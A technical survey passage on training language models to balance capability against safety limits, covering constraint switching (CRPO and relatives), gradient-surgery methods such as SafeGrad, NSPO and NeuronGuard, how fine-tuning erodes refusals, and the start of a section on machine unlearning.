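Constraint switching enforces a safety limit without a multiplier. Training takes capability steps while the model's measured cost is within the limit, and suppression steps while it is over. This is a form of alternating training in which the measured cost, rather than a fixed block length, determines when to switch. MAXRIGHT also measures before choosing an objective, but it compares how far each objective is from its best value, whereas constraint switching only checks the cost against the limit.

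### The CRPO algorithm

Upadhyay, Moon and Hashemi (2025), in *Optimization via First-Order Switching Methods*, credit the basic rule to the mathematician Naum Shor. Xu, Liang and Lan (2021), in *CRPO*, adapted it to reinforcement learning with a reward and one or more costs, each with its own limit. Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO) repeats these steps:

1. Estimate how much reward and how much of each cost the current model's actions lead to.
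2. Average the cost estimates over a batch and compare each average with its limit plus a small tolerance.
3. If every cost passes, take one step that raises the reward.
4. If any cost fails, pick one that does and take one step that lowers it, ignoring the reward.

The method returns one of the models that passed the check, chosen at random. For a chatbot, the reward would be helpfulness and the cost would be a harm score. An ordinary algorithm such as PPO could update the model at each step.

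CRPO bases each step on the latest measurement alone, so it avoids the lag of a Lagrange multiplier, and the developer doesn't have to choose a starting value or learning rate for λ. The developer still has to set the tolerance, but Xu and colleagues found that a wide range of values worked.

They prove that after T steps, the expected shortfall in reward relative to the best model within the limits and the expected excess over each limit are both at most proportional to 1/√T. This holds even if the starting model is unsafe. Halving both bounds takes four times as many steps. For a comparable multiplier method, the bound on the excess shrank only as 1/T^¼, so halving it took 16 times as many steps. The proof shows that either the run contained enough reward steps for a standard convergence argument, or the models that passed the check were already as good on average as the best permitted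 one.

The theorem provides little numerical assurance for a language model. Its simplest version applies to a model that stores a number for every combination of situation and action, and the bound grows with the square root of the number of combinations. That number is enormous for a language model, because the situation is all the text so far. Another version covers a two-layer neural network but adds an error that shrinks with the eighth root of the network's width, so halving the error requires a network 256 times as wide.

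Xu and colleagues tested CRPO on two simulated control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging a two-jointed arm. Each task had two costs, and CRPO kept them almost exactly at their limits. The multiplier method also ended within the limits, but it enforced them too strongly or too weakly during training and earned less reward. The researchers had tuned the multiplier's learning rate but started the multiplier at zero, which probably delayed its response.

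### Switching frequency in place of a multiplier

In the toy problem, keeping the suppression loss within the limit of 0.125 requires θ to be at least 0.5. At θ = 0.5 the limit is met, so training takes a capability step, which lowers θ to 0.35. Three suppression steps then raise θ to 0.415, 0.474 and 0.526, which meets the limit again, so the next step is a capability step. This ratio of three suppression steps to one capability step matches the λ = 3 that the multiplier method found.

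The match is only approximate at this learning rate. θ usually overshoots the limit on its way back, so every third round needs only two suppression steps. Training settles into eight suppression steps for every three capability steps, or about 2.67 to 1. With a learning rate of 0.01, the ratio is 2.96 to 1.

Upadhyay and colleagues give a general reason why switching resembles training on a weighted sum. At the solution, the gradient of L_C + λL_S is zero. Dividing by 1 + λ gives a weighted sum, with weight 1/(1 + λ) on capability and λ/(1 + λ) on suppression. Choosing one objective at random at each step, with these weights as probabilities, would give the same expected update. Switching uses the two objectives in roughly the same proportions without needing a value for λ. The researchers call the argument informal because the right λ changes during training.

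The match also assumes equal learning rates. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version of switching with separate step sizes for the objective and the constraint. If suppression steps in the toy problem were half as long, training would need about twice as many, but θ would still hover around 0.5.

Training takes a suppression step only from a model that is over the limit, so with λ = 3, about three quarters of the models produced during training are over it (8 of every 11 in the toy problem). A developer who stops at an arbitrary step will therefore probably get a model that is slightly too permissive. CRPO avoids this by drawing its output from the models within the limit, which in the toy problem have θ at 0.507, 0.531 or 0.546. Setting the limit a little stricter than necessary would also help.

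Switching may also reach models that no fixed weights select. Upadhyay and colleagues show that it approximates gradient descent on L_C + k · max(0, L_S − d) with a large k. If the limit d is 0.7 and three models have losses (0, 1), (0.6, 0.6) and (1, 0), the (0.6, 0.6) model minimizes this combined loss whenever k is above 2. Gradient steps in a real network might still fail to find such a model.

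### Swings, noise and delay

With a learning rate of 0.1, the toy suppression loss swings between 0.10 and 0.21 around its limit of 0.125. Smaller steps shrink the swing but slow training. For smooth convex losses, getting ten times closer to the optimum takes ten times as many steps under the standard bound for gradient descent on a single loss, and a hundred times as many under the bound that Upadhyay and colleagues derive for switching. They argue that this slowdown is inherent to the method. The update direction jumps at the limit, and when the two gradients aren't parallel, the model tends to circle the solution. In their tests on random problems with ten parameters, both losses began to oscillate as the run neared the limit, and a sharper switch made the oscillation worse.

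Estimates of the harmful-answer rate are also noisy. Suppose the limit allows 5% harmful answers and each check grades 128 answers. A model with a true rate of 3% will fail the check about 9% of the time, triggering a needless suppression step. A model with a true rate of 7% will pass about 20% of the time and get a capability step when it needs a suppression step. Grading more answers per check makes both errors less likely. Adding a tolerance above the limit prevents some needless suppression steps but lets more unsafe models pass.

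Training exceeds the limit by more when checks are rare. In the toy problem, checking only every ten steps makes θ swing between about −0.47 and 0.82, and at the low end the suppression loss is nearly nine times the limit. Frequent checks add little work in reinforcement learning, because the model already writes answers at every step and only the grading is extra. With SFT or DPO, each check requires generating a separate set of answers, so a developer will be tempted to check less often.

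### Softer switches near the limit

One remedy is to switch gradually between the objectives. Upadhyay and colleagues weight the suppression gradient by σ(β(L_S − d)) and give the capability gradient the remaining weight. A larger β makes the switch sharper. With β = 50, the toy problem stops oscillating and settles at θ = 0.46, slightly over the limit. With β = 100, the oscillation returns. In their ten-parameter tests, soft switching converged faster and more smoothly than hard switching, which needed smaller steps to stay stable.

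*Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Sel and colleagues, 2024) puts a band around the cost limit. Its method, PCRPO, trains only to lower cost when cost is above the band, and only to raise reward when cost is below it. Inside the band, it uses both gradients. If they are at most 90 degrees apart, it averages them. If they are further apart, it first removes from each the part that opposes the other, then averages the results.

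This can stop training too early. In the toy problem, the two gradients are exactly opposed, so the removal leaves nothing and θ stops as soon as it enters the band. A real model can move in other directions, but it could also stall inside the band before reaching the best point at the limit. Gu and colleagues also tried a band that shrinks to nothing during training, and the cost then settled at the limit.

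PCRPO earned more reward than CRPO, with lower safety cost, on simulated walking and standing-up tasks. The researchers started training on safety only after 640,000 steps, to encourage exploration, so the comparison is a poor guide to fine-tuning a model that already refuses. They also warn that removing conflicts between noisy gradients can bias the update, because the same noise affects both the gradients and their weights.

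Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, combine a multiplier with an immediate correction that applies only when the cost exceeds the limit. Its size depends on the excess divided by the slope of the cost, which approximates the distance back to the limit. At θ = 0.35 in the toy problem, the excess is 0.086 and the slope is 0.65, so the full correction is 0.13 and brings θ to 0.48 in one step. In practice, they aim to cover only part of that distance because noisy gradients make the full correction risky. On simulated navigation and movement tasks, CSPO returned to safety faster than methods that use only a multiplier.

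*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) applies a related idea to fine-tuning language models. Its method follows the SFT gradient unless that would move the model towards the limit too fast, and then makes the smallest change that prevents this. In the toy problem, with very small steps, θ would slow down as it approached 0.5 and stop there without crossing.

### SB-TRPO and the cost of pure safety steps

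Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, object to the suppression steps themselves. They study tasks where no violation is acceptable, so the limit is zero. A switching method may then spend nearly all its time reducing violations and learn little else.

In their example, an agent can earn a reward by entering a certain state and then choosing the safe action there. An untrained agent sometimes chooses the unsafe action, so the quickest way to reduce cost is to stop entering the state. If the agent enters half the time at the start, an idealised method that always reduces cost as fast as possible can never earn more than half of the available reward. A chatbot might similarly learn to avoid a topic instead of learning which questions about it are safe to answer.

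SB-TRPO handles safety and reward in the same update instead of taking separate safety steps. For each update, it first calculates the largest cost reduction possible without changing the model too much. The update must achieve a fixed share of that reduction, 75% in the main experiments, and raises reward within that constraint. Wagner and colleagues prove that, for small agents with exact calculations, this leads to the lowest possible cost and the highest reward available at that cost.

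They compared SB-TRPO with ten other methods in Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks. The table gives the average reward, counting any episode with a violation as zero, and the share of episodes without a violation. CPO is an older method that switches to pure cost reduction when it can't find an update within the limit. The last two methods use Lagrange multipliers.

| Method | Car driving in circles | Point robot reaching goals | Car reaching goals |
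|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 7.5, 99% | 1.6, 68% | 1.4, 66% |
| CPO | 0.96, 99% | −1.3, 86% | −0.73, 82% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11, 81% | 0.09, 79% | 0.23, 75% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 7.5, 86% | 1.3, 47% | 1.2, 45% |

CPO was at least as safe as SB-TRPO on these tasks but hardly accomplished anything. Its updates mostly made no progress on reward or reduced it, which fits the objection to pure safety steps. But SB-TRPO still had a violation in about a third of the episodes where it reached the goal, far above the aim of zero. The comparison leaves out CRPO and PCRPO because Wagner and colleagues could not find public code for them.

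### Switching in language models

Almost all the experimental evidence for switching comes from simulated robots and small mathematical problems, and none of the experiments above involves refusal. The simulator usually records a robot's unsafe events exactly, such as hitting an obstacle. With a chatbot, developers rely on a grader that makes mistakes to measure how harmful the responses are, and the result also depends on which prompts they test.

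The clearest test on language models is *Constraint-Rectified Training for Efficient Chain-of-Thought* (Wu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which used CRPO's rule to shorten a model's reasoning while keeping its accuracy close to that of a frozen copy of the original. If accuracy on a batch fell too far below the copy's, the next step trained the model for accuracy instead of brevity.

They also trained a version with a multiplier. On two mathematics tests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 84.8% accuracy with 3,428 tokens per answer before this training, 84.5% with 2,550 after training with switching, and 82.3% with 2,461 after training with the multiplier. On four other tests, switching was again about two points more accurate than the multiplier, at nearly the same length. These results favour switching, although a better-tuned multiplier might have done as well. The trained models did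 not always stay within the limit on the test questions. With Qwen3-4B, the full method, which adds a second stage to recover accuracy, cut the average length by 45% but also lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 63.0%.

A developer could define a refusal limit in the same relative way, for example by requiring that the model refuse no more harmless prompts than it did before training. The developer would then not need to choose an absolute number in advance.

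Among methods for chatbot safety, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), from Peng and colleagues, comes closest to switching. It sorts the answers in each batch into safe and unsafe instead of switching the objective for the whole batch. Only the unsafe answers train the model to lower its safety cost, with a weight of λ/(1 + λ), where λ is RePO's rising penalty. If λ = 3 and 20% of the answers in a batch are unsafe, lowering the safety cost gets 15% of the total weight. That share falls as unsafe answers become rarer, so RePO shifts between objectives gradually.

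CRPO checks only average costs, so it would take a capability step whenever very safe answers offset the unsafe ones, a problem called safety compensation. RePO's gains over Safe RLHF and SACPO are the best evidence that some form of switching helps with harmful answers, but they don't separate the effect of switching from that of the rising penalty.

OpenAI's reward for GPT-5, as Yuan and colleagues describe it, multiplies helpfulness by safety. This has a similar effect without a schedule, because extra helpfulness raises the reward only to the extent that the answer is safe. The reward also favours refusals that offer some help, which a pure suppression step does not.

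CRPO allows several limits, so a developer could set one for harmful answers and another for over-refusal. But if the model can't meet both at once, training would alternate between the two without taking another step on general helpfulness.

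## Gradient surgery

Gradient surgery changes the gradients themselves before each update and leaves the objectives' weights and timing unchanged. PCRPO does this inside the band around its cost limit. Used on its own, surgery needs no limit, multiplier or block length, only a check at each step for whether the two gradients conflict.

### Removing the opposing component

A small step of size η against a direction u changes a loss with gradient g by about −η g·u, where g·u is the inner product. If the suppression gradient g_S and the capability gradient g_C have a negative inner product, a small gradient descent step on one loss raises the other. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the standard remedy, PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients).

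To stop capability training from raising the suppression loss, subtract a multiple of g_S from g_C so that the remainder is at right angles to g_S. The inner product of g_C − a g_S with g_S is zero when a = (g_C·g_S)/‖g_S‖², so the altered gradient is

g_C′ = g_C − (g_C·g_S / ‖g_S‖²) g_S.

Swapping the two letters gives g_S′. When the inner product is zero or positive, surgery changes nothing.

If g_S = (0, 1) and g_C = (2, −2), their inner product is −2. The altered gradients are g_C′ = (2, −2) + 2(0, 1) = (2, 0) and g_S′ = (0, 1) + ¼(2, −2) = (0.5, 0.5). Symmetric surgery (PCGrad) adds the two. One-sided surgery alters only one gradient and protects the objective whose gradient it leaves intact. The table gives the change in each loss for a small step, in multiples of the learning rate.

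| Update | Direction u | Suppression loss | Capability loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (2, −1) | +1 | −6 |
| Symmetric surgery | (2.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | −4 |
| One-sided, protecting suppression | (2, 1) | −1 | −2 |
| One-sided, protecting capability | (2.5, −1.5) | +1.5 | −8 |

Protecting suppression lowers the suppression loss by as much as a step on suppression alone would, but it does not guarantee the same for capability. If g_S were more than twice as long, the capability loss would rise.

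All of these updates are weighted sums of the original gradients. In this example, symmetric surgery gives 3g_S + 1.25g_C, and protecting suppression gives 3g_S + g_C. Surgery on two gradients therefore chooses new weights at every step, and a developer could take the same step by setting those weights directly. The symmetric version increases the weight of the shorter gradient more.

### Where surgery stops

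Suppose training in the toy problem starts at the capability optimum, θ = −1. The capability gradient there is zero, so there is no conflict, and adding the gradients moves θ to −0.8. At that point the suppression gradient is −1.8 and the capability gradient is 0.2. They point in opposite directions, so projecting either one leaves zero, as happens inside PCRPO's band.

Symmetric surgery cancels both gradients, so θ stays at −0.8. Surgery that protects suppression cancels only the capability gradient, so θ continues towards 1. Surgery that protects capability cancels only the suppression gradient, so θ returns to −1.

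The result of symmetric surgery also depends on the starting point. From θ = 1 it stops at 0.8, and from any point strictly between −1 and 1 it never moves. The plain sum reaches 0 from every starting point.

With many parameters, conflicting gradients are rarely exact opposites. At a cosine of −0.16, for example, projection leaves 98.7% of a gradient's length. On a smooth Pareto front, however, the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions wherever neither is zero, so symmetric surgery can stop at whatever point of the front it reaches. Yu and colleagues prove that for convex losses and small enough steps, PCGrad ends either at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed or at the minimum of the summed loss. They argue that noise from small batches makes exact opposition unlikely in practice, and they saw no slowdown in their experiments.

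One-sided surgery keeps moving along the front until it reaches the protected objective's optimum. Extra parameters can reduce the harm to the unprotected objective. Suppose the toy model has a second parameter φ that affects only capability, through an added loss of ½(φ − 1)². Surgery that protects suppression still drives θ to 1, but φ can also reach 1. Training can still improve the unprotected objective through changes that don't affect the protected one. This could work well in a large model, where many different parameter settings may produce equally good refusals.

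### Protecting refusals from a customer's data

*SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies one-sided surgery to the problem Lisa addresses, which is fine-tuning on customer data that may contain harmful examples. Each step uses one batch of customer data and one batch drawn from 100 safety examples. If the two gradients conflict, SafeGrad projects the customer-data gradient, then adds the safety gradient with weight ρ, normally 1. The safety loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model's answer probabilities on harmful prompts, so the model learns to keep answering those prompts as it did before.

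The two gradients conflicted more as the share of harmful customer data grew. Their cosine similarity was 0.02 when all the examples were benign, −0.05 when a quarter were harmful, and −0.16 when all were harmful.

The table gives harmful scores averaged over customer datasets with 5% to 25% harmful examples. The customer's task was classifying film reviews. "Prompt restored" means fine-tuning without a safety system prompt, then adding one when the model is used.

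| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 49.4% | 53.1% | 45.5% |
| Mixing in safety data | 22.8% | 31.6% | 30.3% |
| Lisa | 32.8% | 50.2% | 21.8% |
| Prompt restored | 11.7% | 16.3% | 9.8% |
| SafeGrad | 4.0% | 2.9% | 5.8% |

SafeGrad's accuracy on the customer's task was within 0.6 points of plain fine-tuning for all three models. On Gemma, raising the harmful share of the data from 5% to 25% raised the harmful score from 3.1% to 37.5% with mixing, but only from 3.3% to 4.2% with SafeGrad.

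Besides using surgery, SafeGrad used a different safety loss from mixing and gave safety much more weight. With 20% harmful data, the harmful score was 32.7% for mixing, 11.7% for surgery with an ordinary SFT safety loss, and 4.4% for the full method. Mixing's 100 safety examples made up about a tenth of its training data, while SafeGrad used a full safety batch at every step.

The measured cosines suggest that the weight ρ could matter a great deal. If the two gradients were equally long and had a cosine of −0.05, their plain sum would make 95% of the progress on suppression that a suppression step makes alone. The suppression loss would rise only if the customer's gradient were more than 20 times as long as the suppression gradient, and a larger ρ could correct that too. Yi and colleagues varied ρ from 0.5 to 100, but only with surgery switched on. The harmful score fell from 4.4% to 3.4%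 at best, and accuracy fell from 93.9% to 92.8%. Running the same sweep without surgery would show how much the projection adds.

They did not measure over-refusal either. Copying the original model's behaviour probably adds less over-refusal than training on refusals, but the safety examples contain only harmful prompts, so no term in the loss discourages refusing harmless prompts outside the customer's task.

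### Protecting capability from safety training

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect capability instead. Their method, NSPO, trains on safety prompts with reinforcement learning and blocks updates that would change how the model processes general text. It works as follows:

1. Run 1,000 general examples, covering common sense, mathematics and code, through the original model. For each weight matrix W, collect the activations that enter it as the columns of a matrix K.
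2. Find the directions that these activations barely use. These are the eigenvectors of KKᵀ with eigenvalues below 0.0005, and they form the columns of a matrix U.
3. During training, multiply every safety gradient for W by UUᵀ, which keeps only the part that acts on those unused directions.

If the resulting change Δ lies in the *null space* of K, meaning ΔK = 0, then (W + Δ)K = WK, and the layer gives the same output as before on the general examples. For example, if all general activations are multiples of (1, 1) and one row of the safety gradient is (3, 1), the projection turns that row into (1, −1), whose dot product with (1, 1) is zero.

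NSPO projects against a whole set of directions, so its update isn't necessarily a weighted sum of two gradients. It also projects at every step, even when there is no conflict. The toy problem has only one parameter, which the model uses for general text, so NSPO would have no free direction and θ would stay at −1. The method relies on large models having free directions.

Niu and colleagues trained two models that already refused most harmful requests. The table gives the share of harmful answers on two safety tests and accuracy on GSM8K. "Half-and-half DPO" uses equal amounts of safety and helpfulness data, and one-shot dualisation calculates a Lagrange multiplier before training.

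| Method | Llama-3-8B: HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B: HarmBench | SORRY-Bench | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.5% | 34.2% | 75.4% | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% |
| Half-and-half DPO | 15.6% | 23.3% | 63.8% | 18.7% | 41.5% | 81.4% |
| One-shot dualisation | 6.8% | 36.5% | 75.0% | 17.8% | 41.3% | 81.7% |
| BFPO | 4.2% | 29.7% | 78.3% | 11.3% | 34.3% | 83.9% |
| NSPO | 0.2% | 16.8% | 76.4% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% |

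NSPO cut harmful answers sharply with almost no loss on GSM8K or MMLU. Its largest loss on the seven capability tests was about three points, on AlpacaEval with Llama. A method called W-DOOR did better than NSPO on SORRY-Bench with Qwen (15.0%), but its GSM8K accuracy fell to 57.9%.

Half-and-half DPO is a weighted sum with one untuned weight, and it trains on stored answers, while NSPO trains on the model's own. A fairer comparison uses the same reinforcement learning without the projection. With no penalty for drifting from the original model, safety was good but capability fell sharply. With the penalty, capability recovered but safety fell. NSPO did well on both, but Niu and colleagues show only one penalty strength, which they give as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another. A tuned penalty might have closed some of the gap, though training would still be slower, since a step on Llama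 took 108 seconds with the penalty and 85 with NSPO.

NSPO also has settings that trade off safety against capability, as a weight does in a blended objective. Collecting activations from more general examples preserved capability better but weakened safety, because it left fewer free directions. Raising the eigenvalue threshold had the opposite effect.

None of the 14 tests measures over-refusal, and the protected examples contain no borderline prompts, so the model could refuse more of them without affecting any reported score. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) applies projection directly to borderline prompts.

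The order of training still matters when two objectives are kept in separate directions. *OrthAlign* (2025) assigns harmlessness and helpfulness to orthogonal subspaces and trains on them in sequence. Each objective did better when it came last. Training on harmlessness first gave a helpfulness win rate of 71.1% and a harmless rate of 88.1%, an average of 79.6%. Training on helpfulness first gave 61.9% and 92.7%, an average of 77.3%.

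### Leaving the choice to chance

*NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) chooses at random which of two conflicting gradients to project, to avoid favouring either objective. Between the two optima of the toy problem, projection removes the chosen gradient entirely and leaves an ordinary step on the other objective, so the method becomes alternating training with the objective chosen at random for each step.

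NeuronGuard is meant to resist attackers who switch off the neurons that refusals depend on. Every 200 steps, it identifies the 5% of neurons in each layer that most strongly indicate a harmful prompt. It then trains the model to refuse even with those neurons switched off, while also training on the customer's task.

On Llama-3.1-8B, with film reviews as the task, five kinds of jailbreak succeeded 15% to 35% of the time without a defence and at most 1% of the time with NeuronGuard. NeuronGuard also cut the success rate of an attack on the safety neurons from 89% to 4%, compared with 22% for the best rival defence. Accuracy on the reviews fell from 93% to 92%. Attack results were similar on Qwen2.5-7B and Falcon3-7B, but Qwen lost seven points on GSM8K.

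Gao and colleagues also tested the plain sum and symmetric surgery in place of the random choice:

| Update | Neuron attack succeeds | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 80% | 59% |
| Symmetric surgery | 22% | 66% |
| Random one-sided surgery | 4% | 92% |

This looks like strong evidence for the random choice, but it is puzzling given the formulas. At a conflicting step, the average of the two possible one-sided updates is exactly halfway between the plain sum and symmetric surgery. To first order, the random method's results should therefore fall between those of the other two, yet it beat both by a wide margin. Randomness might help in some other way, for example through the optimiser's running averages.

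The plain sum may also have been a poor baseline. Its 59% accuracy is not far above guessing with two possible labels, yet mixing in safety data barely reduced accuracy on the same task in the SafeGrad experiments. Gao and colleagues tried three weights on the safety loss with projection, but tested the plain sum only with equal weights. Their safety loss trains the model to give a fixed refusal to harmful prompts, and they report no over-refusal rate.

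### Conflict in individual attention heads

A single projection treats the whole model alike. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, looked for conflict in separate attention heads, the components that let a model combine information from different words. Their method, CAST, gives each head the score

C = ½(1 − cos(g_S, g_C)) · exp(R_C − R_S).

R_C ranks the head from 0 to 1 by how much switching it off changes general ability, and R_S does the same for refusal. With a cosine of −0.2, a head that ranks 0.9 for ability and 0.2 for refusal scores 1.21. Swapping the ranks lowers the score to 0.30. CAST then trains only the quarter of heads with the lowest scores, and only their query matrices, which determine what each head looks for.

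The training data had 10,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. The table gives average general ability, then average safety on three sets of harmful prompts.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1, 67.2 | 76.9, 57.3 | 35.5, 50.1 |
| SFT, all heads | 36.8, 90.6 | 49.9, 88.7 | 26.1, 73.0 |
| PCGrad, all heads | 59.7, 89.8 | 74.1, 77.0 | 38.6, 58.9 |
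| SFT, random quarter | 57.8, 94.4 | 70.5, 78.6 | 30.9, 66.1 |
| SFT, highest-conflict quarter | 56.0, 91.8 | 54.8, 77.3 | 19.3, 70.2 |
| SFT, lowest-conflict quarter | 61.3, 92.6 | 73.3, 81.5 | 32.5, 65.1 |
| PCGrad, lowest-conflict quarter | 64.8, 89.7 | 74.2, 80.4 | 36.5, 65.4 |

PCGrad restored 23 points of Llama's ability and lowered safety by one point. On Qwen and Mistral, it restored 24 and 13 points but lowered safety by 12 and 14 points, which looks more like a different balance between the objectives. Cai and colleagues also used 500 MMLU questions to calculate PCGrad's capability gradient. Mistral's MMLU score rose above its starting value, from 47.0% to 53.1%, so those questions may have improved the model directly. Adding them to the SFT data with a tuned weight would have been a better comparison.

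Much of CAST's gain comes from training fewer heads. On both Llama and Qwen, training a random quarter of the heads left ability 21 points higher than training all of them, and choosing the lowest-conflict quarter added only three or four more. The conflict map also depends on the general task used to build it. When Cai and colleagues used GSM8K instead of MMLU, the lowest-conflict quarter was no longer the best one to train. For Llama, training that quarter gave 63.4% on GSM8K, while training the quarter with the next-lowest conflict gave 83.4%.

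They illustrate over-refusal only with examples, such as a model trained on all heads refusing to work out a babysitter's pay. The harmless half of their data includes prompts made to resemble harmful ones, which they could have used to measure B.

### Does conflict cause the damage?

Yu and colleagues argue that conflicting gradients are harmful when one is also much larger than the other and the losses curve sharply. A step then improves the dominant objective less than expected and worsens the other more than expected. They do not consider conflict harmful by itself, since averaging conflicting gradients is the right way to lower the combined loss.

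The theorem on when PCGrad beats the plain sum after one step has strict conditions. One is that the cosine between the two gradients must be no higher than −2‖g_S‖‖g_C‖/(‖g_S‖² + ‖g_C‖²). At a cosine of −0.16, the strongest conflict in the SafeGrad measurements, one gradient must be at least 12 times as long as the other. At −0.007, the lowest average that Bhandari and colleagues found in sequential DPO, it must be nearly 300 times as long.

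The theorem also needs a learning rate of at least 2/M, where M is the smoothness constant of the summed loss. The convergence proof allows at most 1/M, so no learning rate satisfies both. At 2/M, plain gradient descent can already oscillate without settling, so the theorem proves an advantage only for steps that are too long. PCGrad may still help outside these conditions, but the theorem doesn't show that it does.

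*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad does not minimise any clear objective at each step, which makes its behaviour hard to analyse in general. Kurin and colleagues also found that PCGrad, like other methods they tested, was not consistently better than adding the losses.

Measurements on language models seem to differ on whether there is much conflict to remove. Gao and colleagues found negative inner products in a large fraction of steps, while Bhandari and colleagues found gradients almost at right angles. All of these experiments, including SafeGrad, trained low-rank adapters, so the use of adapters alone cannot explain the difference.

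This is probably partly because they report different statistics. If the cosine averages +0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.05 across steps, it is negative in 42% of steps, so the same run can have frequent conflict and an average cosine near zero.

Conflict between gradients also depends on the losses. Yi and colleagues found no average conflict on benign film reviews, the same task on which Gao and colleagues found frequent conflict. SafeGrad's safety loss trains the model to keep behaving as it already does, so it starts at its minimum, where the gradient is zero. NeuronGuard's safety loss has a much larger gradient because it trains a new behavior, refusing without the neurons that normally produce refusals.

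Averaging over the whole model can also hide conflict. Cai and colleagues sorted Llama's heads by gradient conflict alone and split them into four equal groups, whose average cosines were about −0.26, −0.04, +0.10 and +0.34. If all heads had gradients of equal length, the cosine for the whole set would be only about +0.04.

A small cosine can still matter if it persists over many steps. Suppose each step has length 1 and a constant component of 0.05 against suppression, and the rest is noise that is independent from step to step. After 1,000 steps, the constant component has moved the model 50 units, compared with about 32 for the noise. This could explain why harmful customer data does so much damage with a cosine of only −0.05.

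But surgery can also help when the gradients do not conflict on average. Suppose the customer's gradient has a component along the safety gradient that is +0.05 half the time and −0.05 the other half. One-sided surgery removes only the negative components, which leaves an average of +0.025 in favour of safety. Surgery therefore gives the protected objective a little extra weight even when the conflicts are only noise, so an improvement after surgery does not prove that conflict was the problem.

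The head-level results give some direct evidence on the premise. Across the four quarters, the correlation between gradient conflict alone and MMLU accuracy lost per point of safety gained was −0.13 on Llama, 0.52 on Qwen and 0.67 on Mistral. Combining conflict with the switching-off ranks raised the correlations to between 0.94 and 1.00. Each correlation rests on only four data points, but conflict seems to do the most damage in heads that general ability depends on.

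A cleaner test would compare surgery with the best fixed weights on the same two losses and the same data. None of the experiments with SafeGrad, NSPO, NeuronGuard or CAST makes this comparison, so the claim that surgery beats a well-tuned weighted sum for refusal training is still unproven.

### Conflict that appears during training

Projection's guarantee covers only the next small step, but fine-tuning takes thousands of steps. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that gradients that start at right angles do not stay that way.

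A two-parameter example shows the mechanism. The parameters x and y start at 0, the capability loss is −x + 0.1xy, and the suppression loss is ½y². The capability gradient is initially (−1, 0), so it has no effect on y. As training raises x, the gradient's second component, 0.1x, becomes positive and pushes y down. Early in training, after time t (the learning rate times the number of steps), x is about t and y is about −0.05t². The suppression loss therefore grows as t⁴, so training for twice as long makes it about 16 times as large.

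Springer and colleagues prove that refusals degrade at least this fast early in training if three conditions hold: refusal depends on a few directions along which its loss is steep, the fine-tuning gradient starts out nearly perpendicular to those directions, and curvature bends the gradient towards them. This could explain why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals, but the proof does not establish how strong the bending is for a given model and dataset.

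They conclude that existing defences, including null-space projection and gradient filtering, cannot detect this effect. That seems too strong for SafeGrad, which recalculates both gradients at every step. In the two-parameter example, the suppression gradient becomes (0, y) as soon as y drops below 0. It then conflicts with the capability gradient, so surgery removes the downward push and the drift stays small.

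The objection is stronger against methods that choose what to protect before training starts. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that high-conflict heads may shift during long fine-tuning, while their map stays fixed. NSPO's projection is fixed too, but curvature cannot undo an exact ΔK = 0, because any sum of updates that satisfy this equation also satisfies it. However, the threshold makes the equation only approximate, and general prompts unlike the 1,000 examples may use directions that the projection does not protect. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each parameter separately, can also move the update out of the null space. For example, if it changed the row (1, −1) to (1, −0.5), the product with (1, 1) would be 0.5 instead of 0.

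SafeGrad has a similar gap in coverage. Each step checks for conflict with the gradient of only one small batch, drawn from a set of 100 safety examples. Refusals on topics outside that set may depend on other directions in parameter space, where drift could build up without being detected as a conflict. Developers who rely on gradient surgery should therefore keep testing refusals on those topics during training.

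## Schedules for removing knowledge instead of teaching refusal

A model that refuses to explain something usually still contains the relevant knowledge. *Machine unlearning* tries to remove that knowledge, such as a private record, a copyrighted book or hazardous biology. The developer splits the data into a *forget set*, which contains the knowledge to remove, and a *retain set*, which represents all the knowledge to keep. The suppression objective raises the model's loss on the forget set, and the capability objective keeps its loss on the retain set low.

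H is not used here. Researchers usually compare the model with one retrained from scratch without the forget set, which is impractical for a large model but feasible in small experiments. By this standard, a model can forget too much. If the forget set is a random tenth of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a retrained model still classifies 95% of those photographs correctly because it has learned from similar ones.

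### A suppression loss without a floor

The simplest unlearning method is *gradient ascent*, which reverses SFT by minimising log p(y | x) for each answer y in the forget set. This loss falls without limit as p approaches 0 and its gradient does not fade, whereas an SFT loss on refusals falls to 0 and its gradient fades as the refusal becomes certain. For a simple linear classifier, the gradient for the target class is proportional to 1 − p. It is still at 99% of its maximum when ascent has cut p to 0.01, but at only 1% for a refusal with a probability of 0.99.

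In the toy problem, replacing the suppression loss with −θ means that every suppression step raises θ by 0.1, however high it already is. A weighted sum with weights of 9:1 in favour of suppression then settles at θ = 8 instead of 0.8. With alternating blocks of 50 steps, θ swings between −0.97 and 4.03, and the capability loss peaks at 12.6, compared with 2.0 for the original suppression loss. The gradient of the toy capability loss grows as θ moves away from that loss's minimum, so the next capability block repairs the damage, but a badly damaged language model may not recover so easily.

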